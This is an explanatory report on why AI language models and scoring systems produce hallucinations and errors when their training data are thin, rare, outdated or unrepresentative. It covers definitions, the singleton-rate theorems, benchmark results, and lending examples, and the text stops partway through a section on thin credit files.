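# Hallucination and Limited Training Data in AI Decisions: Causes, Error Rates, Management and Disclosure

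## What hallucination and limited training data mean in AI decisions

In artificial intelligence (AI), a hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a system presents as fact. The term is used mainly for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example. When researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, one of the team, it gave three different titles, all wrong. It also gave three wrong dates for his birthday.

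A wrong birthday does little harm, but the same fault matters more when an organisation acts on a system's output. Banks use AI in credit decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service, according to the OCC (2026), the US regulator of national banks. (The OCC now writes "super intelligence", or SI, instead of "artificial intelligence", citing an executive order of October 2026.) Language models do some of this work. Scoring systems, an older kind of software, do other parts of it. They produce a number or a category instead of prose, such as the probability that a borrower will default or that a scan shows a tumour. Both learn from data, and both become unreliable when the data contain little or nothing about the case at hand.

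### How the systems learn

A developer builds a large language model (LLM) in stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in an enormous body of text. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word more probable. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. The model learns statistical patterns in the text, and these capture many facts because facts shape what people write. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and answer questions, a step that *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) calls fine-tuning. The finished model still composes each answer word by word from learned probabilities, so it produces correct and invented dates by the same procedure, and the two read equally well.

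A scoring system learns from past cases whose outcomes the firm already knows. A lender might supply ten years of loan applications, each labelled "repaid" or "defaulted". The training procedure looks for the combination of income, debts and other details that best separates the two groups, and the system applies it to new applicants. This works only if the details carry information about the outcome. OpenAI illustrates this with pet photographs. A program can learn to tell cats from dogs using millions of labelled pictures, but if the labels give each pet's birthday instead, even the most advanced program will keep making errors because birthdays are essentially random.

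People seldom call an inaccurate score a hallucination, because a score is an estimate rather than a sentence. The OCC also treats scoring models and generative AI separately. Its general principles on model risk apply to models that neither generate content nor act as agents, and its newer framework is mainly for models that do either.

### False, unsupported and missing statements

The meaning of "hallucination" has changed with the technology. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term to machine translation research, where it described translations unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage the source document did not support, even if the passage was true. Chatbots often answer without a source document, and for them the term came to include false statements about the world.

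The two tests can give opposite results for the same answer. Suppose a user gives a model a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asks where Holmes lives. The model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. The reply is true but contradicts the passage. Liu and colleagues expect a summarisation researcher to call it a hallucination and a general question-answering researcher to disagree.

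Their solution is to require explicit assumptions for every test: what counts as true, what the model could see, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. They then split an output *y* into a set of separate claims, C(*y*). A truth function T labels each claim *c* as true, false or unknown for the input *x*. The output counts as a hallucination if T(*x*, *c*) = false for at least one claim in C(*y*), even if all the others are true.

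Under this definition, a claim that nobody can check is "unknown", and Liu and colleagues do not automatically count it as a hallucination. But an employee who reads a summary of a customer's file needs every statement in it to come from the file, so an unsupported statement is a fault even if it later turns out to be true. The broader definition, "false or unsupported", therefore suits decisions better.

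An example from *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) helps distinguish the cases. A model summarises an article reporting that the FDA, the US drug regulator, approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019. Suppose the article also says that the approval covers only adults, but does not name the manufacturer, Merck.

| What happens in the summary | True of the world? | Supported by the article? | What it is |
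|---|---|---|---|
| It has the FDA rejecting the vaccine | No | No | Hallucination on either test |
| It names Merck as the manufacturer | Yes | No | Unsupported statement |
| The article misprints the year as 2009, and the summary repeats it | No | Yes | False statement, faithful to its source |
| It reports the approval but not the limit to adults | Yes | Yes | Omission |

An omission is the absence of something the reader needed. A summary with an omission can still pass a claim-by-claim check, because every claim it makes may be true and supported, and C(*y*) has no entry for a missing sentence. Omissions therefore fall outside the definition of hallucination, but they can still cause harm. A hospital discharge note that leaves out a penicillin allergy can hurt a patient as badly as one that invents a prescription.

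Researchers use different terms for these distinctions. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, uses "factuality hallucination" for conflict with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for conflict with the input. Others use "intrinsic" for output that contradicts the source and "extrinsic" for output that the source can neither confirm nor refute. Knowing which test produced a number matters more than the labels. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) observes that the choice of definition directly shapes what a benchmark measures. A vendor's promise to reduce hallucinations by 40% therefore means little until the vendor names the test. Misreading a fact and trusting misinformation are also separate failures that need separate remedies, according to *HalluWorld* (2026), a benchmark built on the definition of Liu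 and colleagues.

### Why NIST writes "confabulation"

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, prefers the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". The Generative AI Profile of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (NIST AI 600-1, 2024) uses the term for cases where AI systems "generate and confidently present erroneous or false content in response to prompts". The definition also covers output that diverges from the prompt or other input, or that contradicts something the system produced earlier in the same context, but it does not mention omissions.

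NIST explains its choice of "confabulation" in a footnote, citing "some commenters" who objected that "hallucination" and "fabrication" attribute human characteristics to software. This is itself a risk, since people may then misjudge what the software is. The objection also applies to "confabulation" to some extent, because people confabulate too. Lamba and colleagues describe confabulation as filling gaps in information with coherent but inaccurate details. The term still fits the facts better than "hallucination", because a language model that generates a false birthday is filling a gap, not perceiving something that isn't there.

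"Hallucination" remains the more common word. The US Treasury's AI lexicon uses it, for instance. ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*, a law firm commentary, says the lexicon is optional and does not control how anyone interprets a law or contract. NIST's profile is also voluntary, and the agency's *AI Risk Management Framework* page says the parent framework is under revision.

### Four ways the data can fall short

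Sometimes the training data lack the fact a user asks about. *HalluLens*, a hallucination benchmark (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a user who asks about a Hong Kong bookstore named Storyhouse. No such shop exists, so the training data contain nothing about it, but the model still praises its unique collection of novels. A firm meets the same problem whenever a customer asks about something missing from the model's training data, such as the firm's own unpublished refund rules.

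A fact can also be present in the training data but rare. Thousands of web pages may give a president's date of birth, while only one may give a private person's. A model can learn spelling patterns from other words, but it can't infer an arbitrary date from patterns in the rest of the text. Theorists measure this rarity with the singleton rate, the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training observations.

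Data also go out of date. A language model's training text ends at a date called its knowledge cutoff. Bang and colleagues describe a model with a September 2023 cutoff. When a user asks about the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games, the model names Tokyo.

Bang and colleagues argue that the Tokyo answer is not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data and only the world has changed. They reserve the word for output that is inconsistent with the training data or the input, and treat other falsehoods as failures of factuality. The distinction helps developers choose a fix, since they can train a model to stop inventing bookstores but must supply new information to correct an outdated answer about the Olympics. It is hard for anyone else to apply. According to NIST, most developers do not disclose their specific data sources, so a customer firm cannot tell whether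 a false answer matched them. Bang and colleagues faced the same problem, so they assumed that most advanced models had trained on Wikipedia, and they tested for absent facts by asking about things they had made up. Someone who acts on an outdated answer is also no better off because it was once true. When judging decisions, it makes more sense to count any false statement that a system presents as fact as a hallucination, and to consider its origin when choosing how to fix it.

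Training data can also underrepresent some people or situations. If nearly all of a lender's past borrowers drew salaries, a system trained on those loans will judge self-employed applicants by patterns that may not hold for them. Statisticians call this mismatch between training cases and later cases distribution shift. Language models show a version of it. Lamba and colleagues report that models answered Arabic prompts with Western items such as ravioli and whiskey where local ones would have fitted. NIST warns that a model may perform less well in certain dialects and in languages other than English, and that people may wrongly trust it to work equally well for everyone. The groups it serves badly could then be worse off than if no one had used it.

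### Calibration, abstention and retrieval

A system with gaps in its data can still be useful if its confidence matches its accuracy. Such a system is called calibrated, meaning that 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Similarly, if a lender's calibrated system assigns a 10% risk of default to each of a thousand applicants, about a hundred of them should default. Calibration does not require wide knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has learned no Māori and can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, whereas a model that has learned a little has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right.

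A system abstains when it declines to answer or says that it does not know. Accuracy alone does not distinguish abstentions from wrong answers. On a test of factual questions, OpenAI's older model o4-mini and its newer gpt-5-thinking-mini had similar accuracy, at 24% and 22%. But o4-mini abstained on only 1% of the questions and got 75% wrong, while gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52% and got 26% wrong.

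Abstention prevents a false answer but doesn't supply a true one. Retrieval tries to supply one by searching for documents and giving them to the model, so that it doesn't rely on memory alone. This can help when a fact is absent from the training data, rare or out of date, provided that the search finds the right document and the model follows it. Liu and colleagues construct a case in which the model doesn't follow the document. A user asks for the capital of Freedonia, which the question places on the east coast above New York. The search finds a page explaining that Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital, but the model still answers "Freedstadt".

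### From a wrong output to a decision error

A decision error is a wrong outcome in a case caused by a wrong AI output, such as a wrong refusal, diagnosis, payment or piece of advice that someone acts on. Usually, a person has to believe the output for it to cause the error. In a health care example from NIST, a system produces a false summary of a patient's reports, and the doctor who relies on it makes an incorrect diagnosis or recommends the wrong treatment. If the doctor checks the reports and catches the mistake, the hallucination does not lead to a decision error. People often check too little. This tendency to accept a machine's output is called automation bias, and NIST warns that it can make the risks of confabulation worse.

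When a decision depends on whether a score passes a cutoff, an error in the score changes the decision only if it puts the score on the wrong side of the cutoff. Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default exceeds 10%, and a sound estimate for one applicant would be 4%. If the system estimates 7%, the output is wrong but the applicant still gets the loan. If it estimates 12%, the lender refuses a loan it should have made. The share of wrong decisions can therefore be much lower than the share of wrong outputs. It can also be much higher, since one false sentence in a standard letter may mislead thousands of customers.

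A system's permissions can matter more than how advanced it is. The OCC suggests that banks may classify risk by the potential consequences of failure. It observes that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could be more dangerous than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts.

Responsibility for the result is often split between the firm that builds the model or system (the developer) and the firm that uses it on its own customers, staff or cases (the deployer). A hospital that buys a summarising tool is a deployer, and a bank that trains its own credit model and uses it to make lending decisions is both. When the two are separate, each has evidence the other lacks. The developer knows what went into the training data, while the deployer sees the real cases and learns, sometimes years later, which loans went bad or which diagnoses were wrong.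 Their legal duties also differ, and how they should divide the work in practice is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clearer coordination and responsibilities across developers, deployers and users among the work that remains.

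## How gaps in training data lead language models to state falsehoods

A language model can state a false birthday even if every page it trained on was correct. The explanation begins with a statistical problem much older than language models: how to estimate from a sample the chance that the next observation will be something the sample doesn't contain.

### Estimating what the data lack

Suppose ten web pages each give one person's birthday. Four give Albert Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three give the birthdays of three different private people. The probability that an eleventh page would cover someone who appears on none of the ten is called the missing mass. Statisticians can't calculate it directly from the sample, since it concerns people the sample leaves out, but Alan Turing found a way to estimate it, which I. J. Good published in 1953. The estimate is the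 share of observations that occur exactly once, which here is three pages out of ten, or 30%.

To see why this works, suppose we remove one page and check whether the other nine mention the same person. They do if the page was about Einstein or Curie, but not if it was about one of the private people. So in three cases out of ten, someone who had read only the other nine pages would have learned nothing about the person on the removed page.

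This share is the singleton rate. Three of the five people in the sample appear only once, but the rate is 30%, not 60%, because it is a share of the ten pages rather than of the people. Ten observations are far too few for a reliable estimate, as the error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of observations.

The missing mass may persist even when the sample is most of the web. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) gives three reasons. In many large collections, a constant share of the items appears exactly once, however much data people add. Developers also delete duplicates from their training text. And some documents, such as the notes of public meetings, are full of unremarkable facts that appear nowhere else.

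### Why a good predictor invents facts

Kalai and Vempala connected Turing's estimate to hallucination. One of their examples is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. A model that predicts text well should learn that people write such sentences and that "sandwich" often follows "tuna", which is useful for suggesting words on a phone keyboard. But if the same model generates such sentences on its own, it will combine names, meals and places that fit the pattern, and almost all of the combinations will be false.

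Their theorem derives from this a minimum rate of hallucination. It covers arbitrary facts, which no rule or pattern could reveal, such as who ate what. It excludes arithmetic because a model can learn the rule. The theorem assumes that each training document contains at most one arbitrary fact, that all the documents are true, and that false statements of the same kind far outnumber true ones. It also assumes that every statement missing from the training data is equally likely to be true, and that the model generates text without a prompt.

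The model must also be calibrated in Kalai and Vempala's sense, which compares how often a model generates statements with how often those statements occur in real text. For example, the statements that a calibrated model generates with a probability of one in a million also have an average probability of one in a million in real text. Ordinary calibration instead compares a system's confidence with its accuracy.

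Now suppose the missing mass is 20%, so that a fifth of the facts in new text are absent from the training data. A calibrated model has to devote about a fifth of its own output to statements it never saw in training. It has no way to tell the true ones from the false ones, and nearly all of them are false. About a fifth of its output is therefore false too. The exact result holds with a probability of at least 99%:

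hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√*n*

The third term allows for unseen statements that happen to be true, and the last for the error in Turing's estimate.

The minimum rate of false statements depends on the kind of fact. If half of all posts about people's lunches describe a lunch mentioned nowhere else in the training data, about half of the lunches that a calibrated model generates will be false. References to published articles usually appear in several places, so the theorem does not imply that a model must invent them. Chatbots are notorious for inventing them anyway, which suggests that missing facts are only part of the explanation.

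### Judging a statement and generating one

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (*Nature*, 2026) reach a more general result in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* by comparing generating a valid statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Judging looks easier, because a system that generates only valid statements must in effect have judged all the alternatives.

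Imagine a quiz in which half the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take it, since it assigns a probability to every statement. A statement counts as "judged valid" if the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. The theorem then ties the two error rates together:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

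Here err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the share of quiz statements it misjudges, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, is a simple measure of miscalibration that compares the share of the model's output above the cutoff with the share of the training text above it.

The proof considers the two ways a model can fail the quiz. The first is to accept an error. The quiz presents any particular error with a probability of 1/(2|E|), but the model generates an accepted error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as often. The second is to reject a valid statement because the model gives it too low a probability. Real text still contains such statements, and a model with a small δ has to place about as much of its output below the cutoff as real text does. Valid statements below the cutoff can account for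 a probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the output there consists of errors. Valid statements make up half of the quiz, so the factor of two appears again.

Birthdays give a simple check of the inequality. Nobody can do better than a coin toss at judging whether an unfamiliar person's stated birthday is right, so the quiz error is 50%, and the inequality implies a generation error close to 100%. This matches the error rate from guessing one of 365 dates, which is wrong 364 times out of 365.

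Pretraining tends to keep δ small. If a model placed too much or too little of its output above the cutoff, rescaling its probabilities would improve its predictions, and pretraining adjusts the model to make such improvements. Later training can increase δ. On a multiple-choice test, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training.

### Putting numbers into the bound

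Kalai and colleagues apply their inequality to arbitrary facts and again find a minimum error rate close to the singleton rate. The new version covers questions as well as unprompted text and allows the training data to contain answers such as "I don't know". Its correction terms also differ. They are δ; 2/|E|, where |E| is now the number of wrong answers to a question; and (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N*, where *N* is the number of training observations.

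If 2,000 of 10,000 birthday observations are of birthdays that appear only once, the singleton rate is 20%. This does not necessarily mean that a calibrated model must get about 20% of birthdays wrong. The table shows the calculation with miscalibration set to zero.

| Theorem | Observations | Singleton rate | Less: few wrong dates per person | Less: sample size | Minimum error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
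| Kalai and Vempala | 10,000 | 20% | 82 points | 7 points | None |
| Kalai and Vempala | 1 billion | 20% | 82 points | 0.02 points | None |
| Kalai and colleagues | 10,000 | 20% | 0.5 points | 90 points | None |
| Kalai and colleagues | 1 billion | 20% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points | 19% |

With 10,000 observations of birthdays, neither theorem guarantees any errors. The older one guarantees none for birthdays at any scale, because each person has only 364 wrong dates and the formula subtracts 300/364, or 0.82, from the minimum error rate. It works better for facts with a practically unlimited number of false alternatives, such as lunches, where 10,000 observations and the same singleton rate give a minimum of 13%. The newer theorem works for birthdays but needs far more data. A firm that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand records can't use either formula to predict its error rate, because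 both describe what happens at the scale of the web.

The 19% is also an average that assumes people ask each question as often as the training text covers it. If a bank's customers mostly ask about things the web seldom mentions, the error rate could be much higher. But nobody can use the same assumptions to prove that all calibrated models have an error rate much above the singleton rate, because Kalai and colleagues describe a calibrated learning method whose error rate stays at about that level.

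### Experiments with facts seen once

Commercial developers rarely reveal their training data, so researchers have tested the theory on small models they trained themselves. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) began with bigram models, which predict each item from only the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, co-star, title, director, genre and year. They set the singleton rate by changing how often records repeated, then had each model generate 10,000 records.

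As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50% in a nearly straight line. The direction fits the theory, but the slope is only half of what a perfectly calibrated model would show. This is consistent with the theorem because miscalibration rose along with the singleton rate. The singleton rate alone therefore predicts the error rate poorly, even in a controlled experiment.

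Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned four language models, two from the T5 family and two from the GPT-2 family, on 10,000 invented biographies. This time they also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating some training examples. When the singleton rate was about 28%, repeating 5% of the examples ten times in the last stage of training reduced the smallest model's hallucination rate by roughly 40%. Repetition had made the model more confident about some facts, so it generated those more often and doubtful ones less often.

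The size of the effect depended on the model. For the two GPT-2 models, repetition at the end made hallucination worse, and repetition at the start reduced it by only 8–10%. For the T5 models, repetition at the start did not change the final hallucination rate. Repeating examples at both the start and the end helped none of the four models.

With this method, a model can hallucinate less overall without getting any better at the questions people ask it. The 40% figure is for biographies that the model generated freely, so it could keep to people who appeared often in its training data. In a business, the customer chooses the subject. Miao and Kearns tested this case separately by asking for particular facts, such as a named person's birthday. Accuracy on those questions stayed about level after the repetition, whereas it kept improving slowly with ordinary training.

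### Invented concepts as a stand-in for rare ones

Outsiders can't count how often a fact appeared in a larger model's training data, so larger models need a different test. Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, asked about things that almost certainly never appeared in that data. They recombined pieces of real names to make 62,411 plausible fake ones, such as the field of "entermolecule chemistry" and the conference "Methods in Intelligent Human", and discarded any that turned up in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A second model judged whether each answer was an abstention, and every other answer counted as a hallucination.

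Across six widely used models, the hallucination rate was 16.2% when they were asked whether an invented term existed and 33.4% when they were asked what it meant. Google's newer Gemini 3.6 Flash, which Jung and Gonen tested on a subset, abstained or denied that the term existed in 94% of the existence questions, but explained the meaning of 42% of the terms. A customer who asks how to claim a nonexistent discount is likewise assuming that it exists.

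Since real users mostly ask about real things, the benchmark's value depends on whether invented concepts resemble rare ones. Jung and Gonen compared eight models across different questions and types of concept, giving 64 combinations. Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.777 with those on rare concepts (at most 15 matches in the document collection), but at only 0.306 with those on common concepts (at least 500 matches).

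This is good evidence that models treat rare and nonexistent concepts alike, but weaker evidence of how often they are wrong. Every substantive answer about an invented concept is false, whereas an answer about a rare disease may be correct, and refusing to answer may withhold something useful. The benchmark is best read as a test of whether a model declines to answer when it has little information. Jung and Gonen also checked 64 refusals by hand and found that 17% contained false information about something related.

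### Errors about facts the model has seen

Missing data can't explain why chatbots invent references to articles that are mentioned many times on the web. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, offer an explanation based on memory. They assume that the model has seen every fact, that the data contain no mistakes and that training works perfectly, so the only limit is how much the model can store.

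Guo and Li prove that a model with limited memory minimises the usual training loss by giving every true fact the same high confidence, most false statements no confidence, and a fraction *q* of false statements the same confidence as the facts. Similarly, a doorman who can memorise only the initials of each guest on a long list lets in every guest, but also any stranger with the right initials. He could turn away some of these strangers only by also turning away guests with the same initials. The model needs log₂(1/*q*) bits of memory per fact, so each extra bit per fact halves the number of false statements given the same confidence as facts.

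Each additional bit stored per true statement halves the number of false statements that pass as true, so many bits are needed when false statements are numerous. Suppose 10,000 of the ten trillion possible 13-digit account numbers are valid. With 10 bits per valid number, about one false number in a thousand passes, which is still nearly ten billion. With about 30 bits, the number of false ones that pass falls to about 10,000, the same as the number of valid ones.

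This undermines a common remedy, accepting an answer only when the model's confidence is high enough. In Guo and Li's solution, some false statements have the same score as the true ones, so any cutoff accepts both or rejects both. More generally, with a fixed amount of memory, a system can accept fewer false statements only by rejecting more true ones.

Guo and Li tested this by training tiny transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. As the theory predicts, some wrong strings scored as high as right ones. They also fine-tuned a two-billion-parameter model on 10,000 invented identification numbers or on real ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. Across twelve runs, the information the model used was within 14–22% of the theoretical minimum for its error rates. The real ISBNs were no easier than the invented numbers.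 The models only had to recognise facts, not write about them, so the results support the explanation for invented references but don't settle it. It is also unknown how much memory a commercial model devotes to any one kind of fact. It may be far less than the model's billions of parameters could hold, because grammar and reasoning use the same memory.

A model can also be badly suited to a task. OpenAI asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Language models process text in chunks, here D, EEP, SEE and K, rather than letter by letter. A related model got the right answer by spelling the word out step by step, so more data about letters wasn't necessary.

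Errors and outdated facts in the training text can lead a model to state more falsehoods than the minimum given by the singleton theorems, which assume perfectly true data and an unchanging world. A popular misconception adds nothing to the singleton rate because thousands of pages repeat it, but a model can learn it as thoroughly as a true fact. A model can also state a firm's old fees if more pages quote the old fee schedule than the new one. Training after the pretraining stage reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, according to OpenAI, but it can't correct a fee that changed later.

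### Repetition and fine-tuning

The theorems single out facts that appear once because Turing's estimate depends on them. A model may still not learn a fact that appears twice. The concepts that Jung and Gonen classed as rare could have as many as 15 matches, and models handled them much like invented concepts. Jung and Gonen chose those limits for the comparison, and the limits don't mark the point at which a model learns something. Learning also depends on memory and on competition from everything else in the training data.

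Firms often try to fill the gaps by fine-tuning a model on their own documents, but this can make hallucination worse. OpenAI cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues in which simple fine-tuning on new information first lowered the hallucination rate and later raised it. Miao and Kearns cite work by Kang and colleagues in which unfamiliar examples in fine-tuning increased hallucination. In Guo and Li's theory, by contrast, extra training on a set of facts should lead the model to devote more memory to them. These results may be compatible, since a model could get better at the facts in the new documents while also learning to answer questions it has no information about.

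Specialised models don't always hallucinate less than general-purpose ones. When Jung and Gonen asked about invented medical terms, Google's MedGemma hallucinated on 47% of questions and its general-purpose counterpart on 90%. But the medical model BioMistral hallucinated on 76%, compared with 67% for the general model it was tested against. On invented legal terms, the legal model SaulLM hallucinated on 90% of questions and the general model on 64%, so training on legal text doesn't ensure that a model will recognise a legal term that doesn't exist. The specialised and general models differ in more than the facts they learned, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of new information.

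### Loosening the assumptions

Kalai and Vempala's theorem depends on strong assumptions, including that unseen statements are equally likely to be true and, on average, equally common. Without the assumption that they are equally common, the error term grows with the size of the training data, and the guaranteed minimum hallucination rate eventually disappears. The theorem therefore left open the possibility that enough data would eliminate hallucination.

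Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, close the loophole by dropping the second part and still proving a minimum error rate that doesn't shrink as the data grow. This minimum is the missing mass divided by *K* + 1, where *K* is the largest number of facts the world could contain. With a million possible facts and a missing mass of 20%, it is about one error in five million statements. More data therefore can't guarantee zero errors, but the result is little help in estimating how many errors to expect.

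They also define a model's innovation rate as the share of its output that appears nowhere in the training data, and show that almost all of that new output must be false if truths are rare and unseen statements are equally plausible. This finding is more useful than their other one because a developer could measure the innovation rate without knowing anything about the missing mass. Das and Srivastava measured it in small models trained on 2,350 customer reviews, and it closely followed the hallucination rate. But they counted a sentence as a hallucination if a judge thought it couldn't be a review, and didn't check whether it was true.

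The assumption that all unseen statements are equally plausible is hard to accept except for facts like birthdays, since a model can write a correct sum it has never seen. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) instead assume there is a middle group of statements that the data make plausible but do not settle. A model that proposes these statements makes, on average, one discovery for every hallucination if each has an even chance of being true, or one for every nine hallucinations if the chance is one in ten.

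Uzunoglu and colleagues trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, and checked the proposals against results from after the models' knowledge cutoffs. Training sets with more singletons consistently led to more discoveries. The data gaps that lead models to make false statements therefore also allow them to make new true ones. This tradeoff suits a laboratory that tests every proposal better than a bank that sends answers straight to customers, where the risk outweighs the benefit.

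### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) go further in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, using the theory of computation to argue that no language model can ever be free of hallucination. They number all possible models and all possible questions, then define the correct answer to question 1 as something other than model 1's answer, the correct answer to question 2 as something other than model 2's answer, and so on. Every model therefore gets at least one question wrong.

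The argument is valid, but it defines the correct answers to differ from the models' answers. It proves that no model is right in every conceivable world, but not that a model must be wrong about the actual one. Mohsin and colleagues avoid this problem with a second argument, based on Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever finish running. Any model that always answers yes or no to this question must therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs.

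The argument's weak point is its assumption that the system always answers. A system asked whether a program will finish could run it for a minute, answer "yes" if it finishes and otherwise say that it doesn't know. It would never be wrong. OpenAI gives a similar example of a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which can give the chemical symbol for gold and the sum of 3 and 8, and answers "I don't know" to everything else. Mohsin and colleagues count refusing as a failure too, because it leaves the system incomplete. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether declining to answer is a failure. For a decision about a loan or a prescription, declining is often the better outcome.

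Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies only to models that are calibrated in their special sense, meaning that they reproduce the frequencies of real text. It doesn't prove that hallucination is inevitable either, despite the paper's title, and they warn against reading it that way. A model that abstains whenever it lacks the facts does not meet the calibration condition. Developers can train models to abstain after pretraining, although common scoring rules reward guessing instead.

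Abstaining has a drawback. The models that abstained most on Jung and Gonen's invented concepts also tended to abstain more on common ones, so some of their apparent caution was a general tendency not to answer. In Das and Srivastava's framework, a model can rule out hallucination completely only by never generating anything outside its training data, which would prevent it from writing an original letter. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, find a similar tradeoff in a more abstract setting, where an algorithm receives examples from an unknown language and has to produce new ones. For some collections of languages, no algorithm can succeed if its errors must eventually stop, but one can if errors may continue forever while becoming vanishingly rare.

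Retrieval can ease the trade-off, because a fact in a searchable document doesn't have to fit in the model's memory. Jung and Gonen noticed that chatbots with web search often recognised that a concept was invented when the search found nothing. They expect search to help less with rare concepts, where the model may still misread the few matches returned. They also expect it to help less in languages with less material online. In health care and national security, privacy or safety rules may prevent searching.

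## How thin or unrepresentative data distort scoring and prediction systems

A language model can retrieve a fact it lacks, but a scoring system can't look up whether a new applicant will repay a loan. It has to estimate this from similar past borrowers. The estimate is poor if there were few of them, if the records contain little about each one, or if an earlier decision kept some of them out of the records.

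### Small groups near a cut-off

Suppose a lender has records of 20,000 past borrowers, of whom 19,800 drew salaries and 200 were self-employed. The true default rate is 10% in both groups, but the lender has to estimate each rate from its records. The standard error measures how far such an estimate typically falls from the truth:

standard error = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

Here *p* is the true rate and *n* is the number of borrowers. The standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for the salaried group and 2.1 points for the self-employed. In 95% of cases, the estimated rate will lie between about 9.6% and 10.4% for the salaried group and between about 5.8% and 14.2% for the self-employed.

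Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose estimated risk exceeds 12%. Salaried applicants are almost certain to stay below the cut-off, because their estimate would have to be wrong by more than nine standard errors to exceed it. But there is about a 15% chance that 25 or more of the 200 self-employed borrowers happened to default, which would put their estimate above 12%. The lender would then refuse every self-employed applicant, although they are as good a risk as the others. Everyone in the group gets the same wrong estimate, so the errors don't cancel out. Chance can also work in a group's favour. If the true rate among the self-employed were 14%, they would have roughly a one-in-four chance of getting loans that the lender meant to refuse.

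Most scoring systems learn one pattern from everybody rather than estimating a separate rate for each group. This makes the estimates for small groups steadier but pulls them towards whatever holds for the majority.

Overall accuracy barely reflects these problems. If 1% of applicants are self-employed, a system that is right about 95% of salaried applicants and 60% of self-employed ones is right about 94.65% of all applicants. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) calculates how easily an audit can miss such a group. In its example, the error rate is 15% for a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases and 2% for everyone else, and the limit is 5%. An audit of 400 cases passes the system 85% of the time. An audit of 1,600 passes it practically every time, because a larger sample only measures the average error rate more precisely, and that average is below the limit. Random sampling would need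 31,200 cases to give an acceptable subgroup of this size an 80% chance of passing a test of its own. Only about 312 of those cases would come from the subgroup, so a firm that can select test cases by subgroup needs far fewer.

### What more data would remove

Even a lender that knew the 10% rate exactly couldn't tell which applicants would lose their jobs and default. Statisticians call this randomness aleatoric uncertainty, and uncertainty due to lack of knowledge epistemic uncertainty. *JUCAL* (2026) gives a practical way to tell them apart: more cases reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more information about each case reduces aleatoric uncertainty. For example, a lender might use bank statements to split a group with a 10% default rate into two groups with rates of 3% and 17%. But it would then have to estimate two rates from the same borrowers, so its epistemic uncertainty would usually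 rise.

It also matters where the additional cases come from. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example where all the training data come from one kind of case and the question concerns another. Similarly, if a lender has never lent to students and nothing about salaried workers carries over to them, another million loans to salaried workers won't help it predict whether students will repay, but a few loans to students would. If students receive one loan in 10,000, the lender needs to make on the order of 10,000 loans before it can learn much about them from its records. The example is extreme, since real groups usually have something in common.

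### Thin credit files

A US credit score is based on a person's borrowing history, and someone with few past loans has a "thin file". In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) measured how much less accurately credit scores predict default for disadvantaged groups. They linked the credit reports of 50 million anonymised people, covering 2009 to 2017, to property records and marketing data. They couldn't observe whether refused mortgage applicants would have repaid a mortgage, so they checked whether applicants fell at least 90 days behind on other debts, such as car loans and credit cards, within two years.

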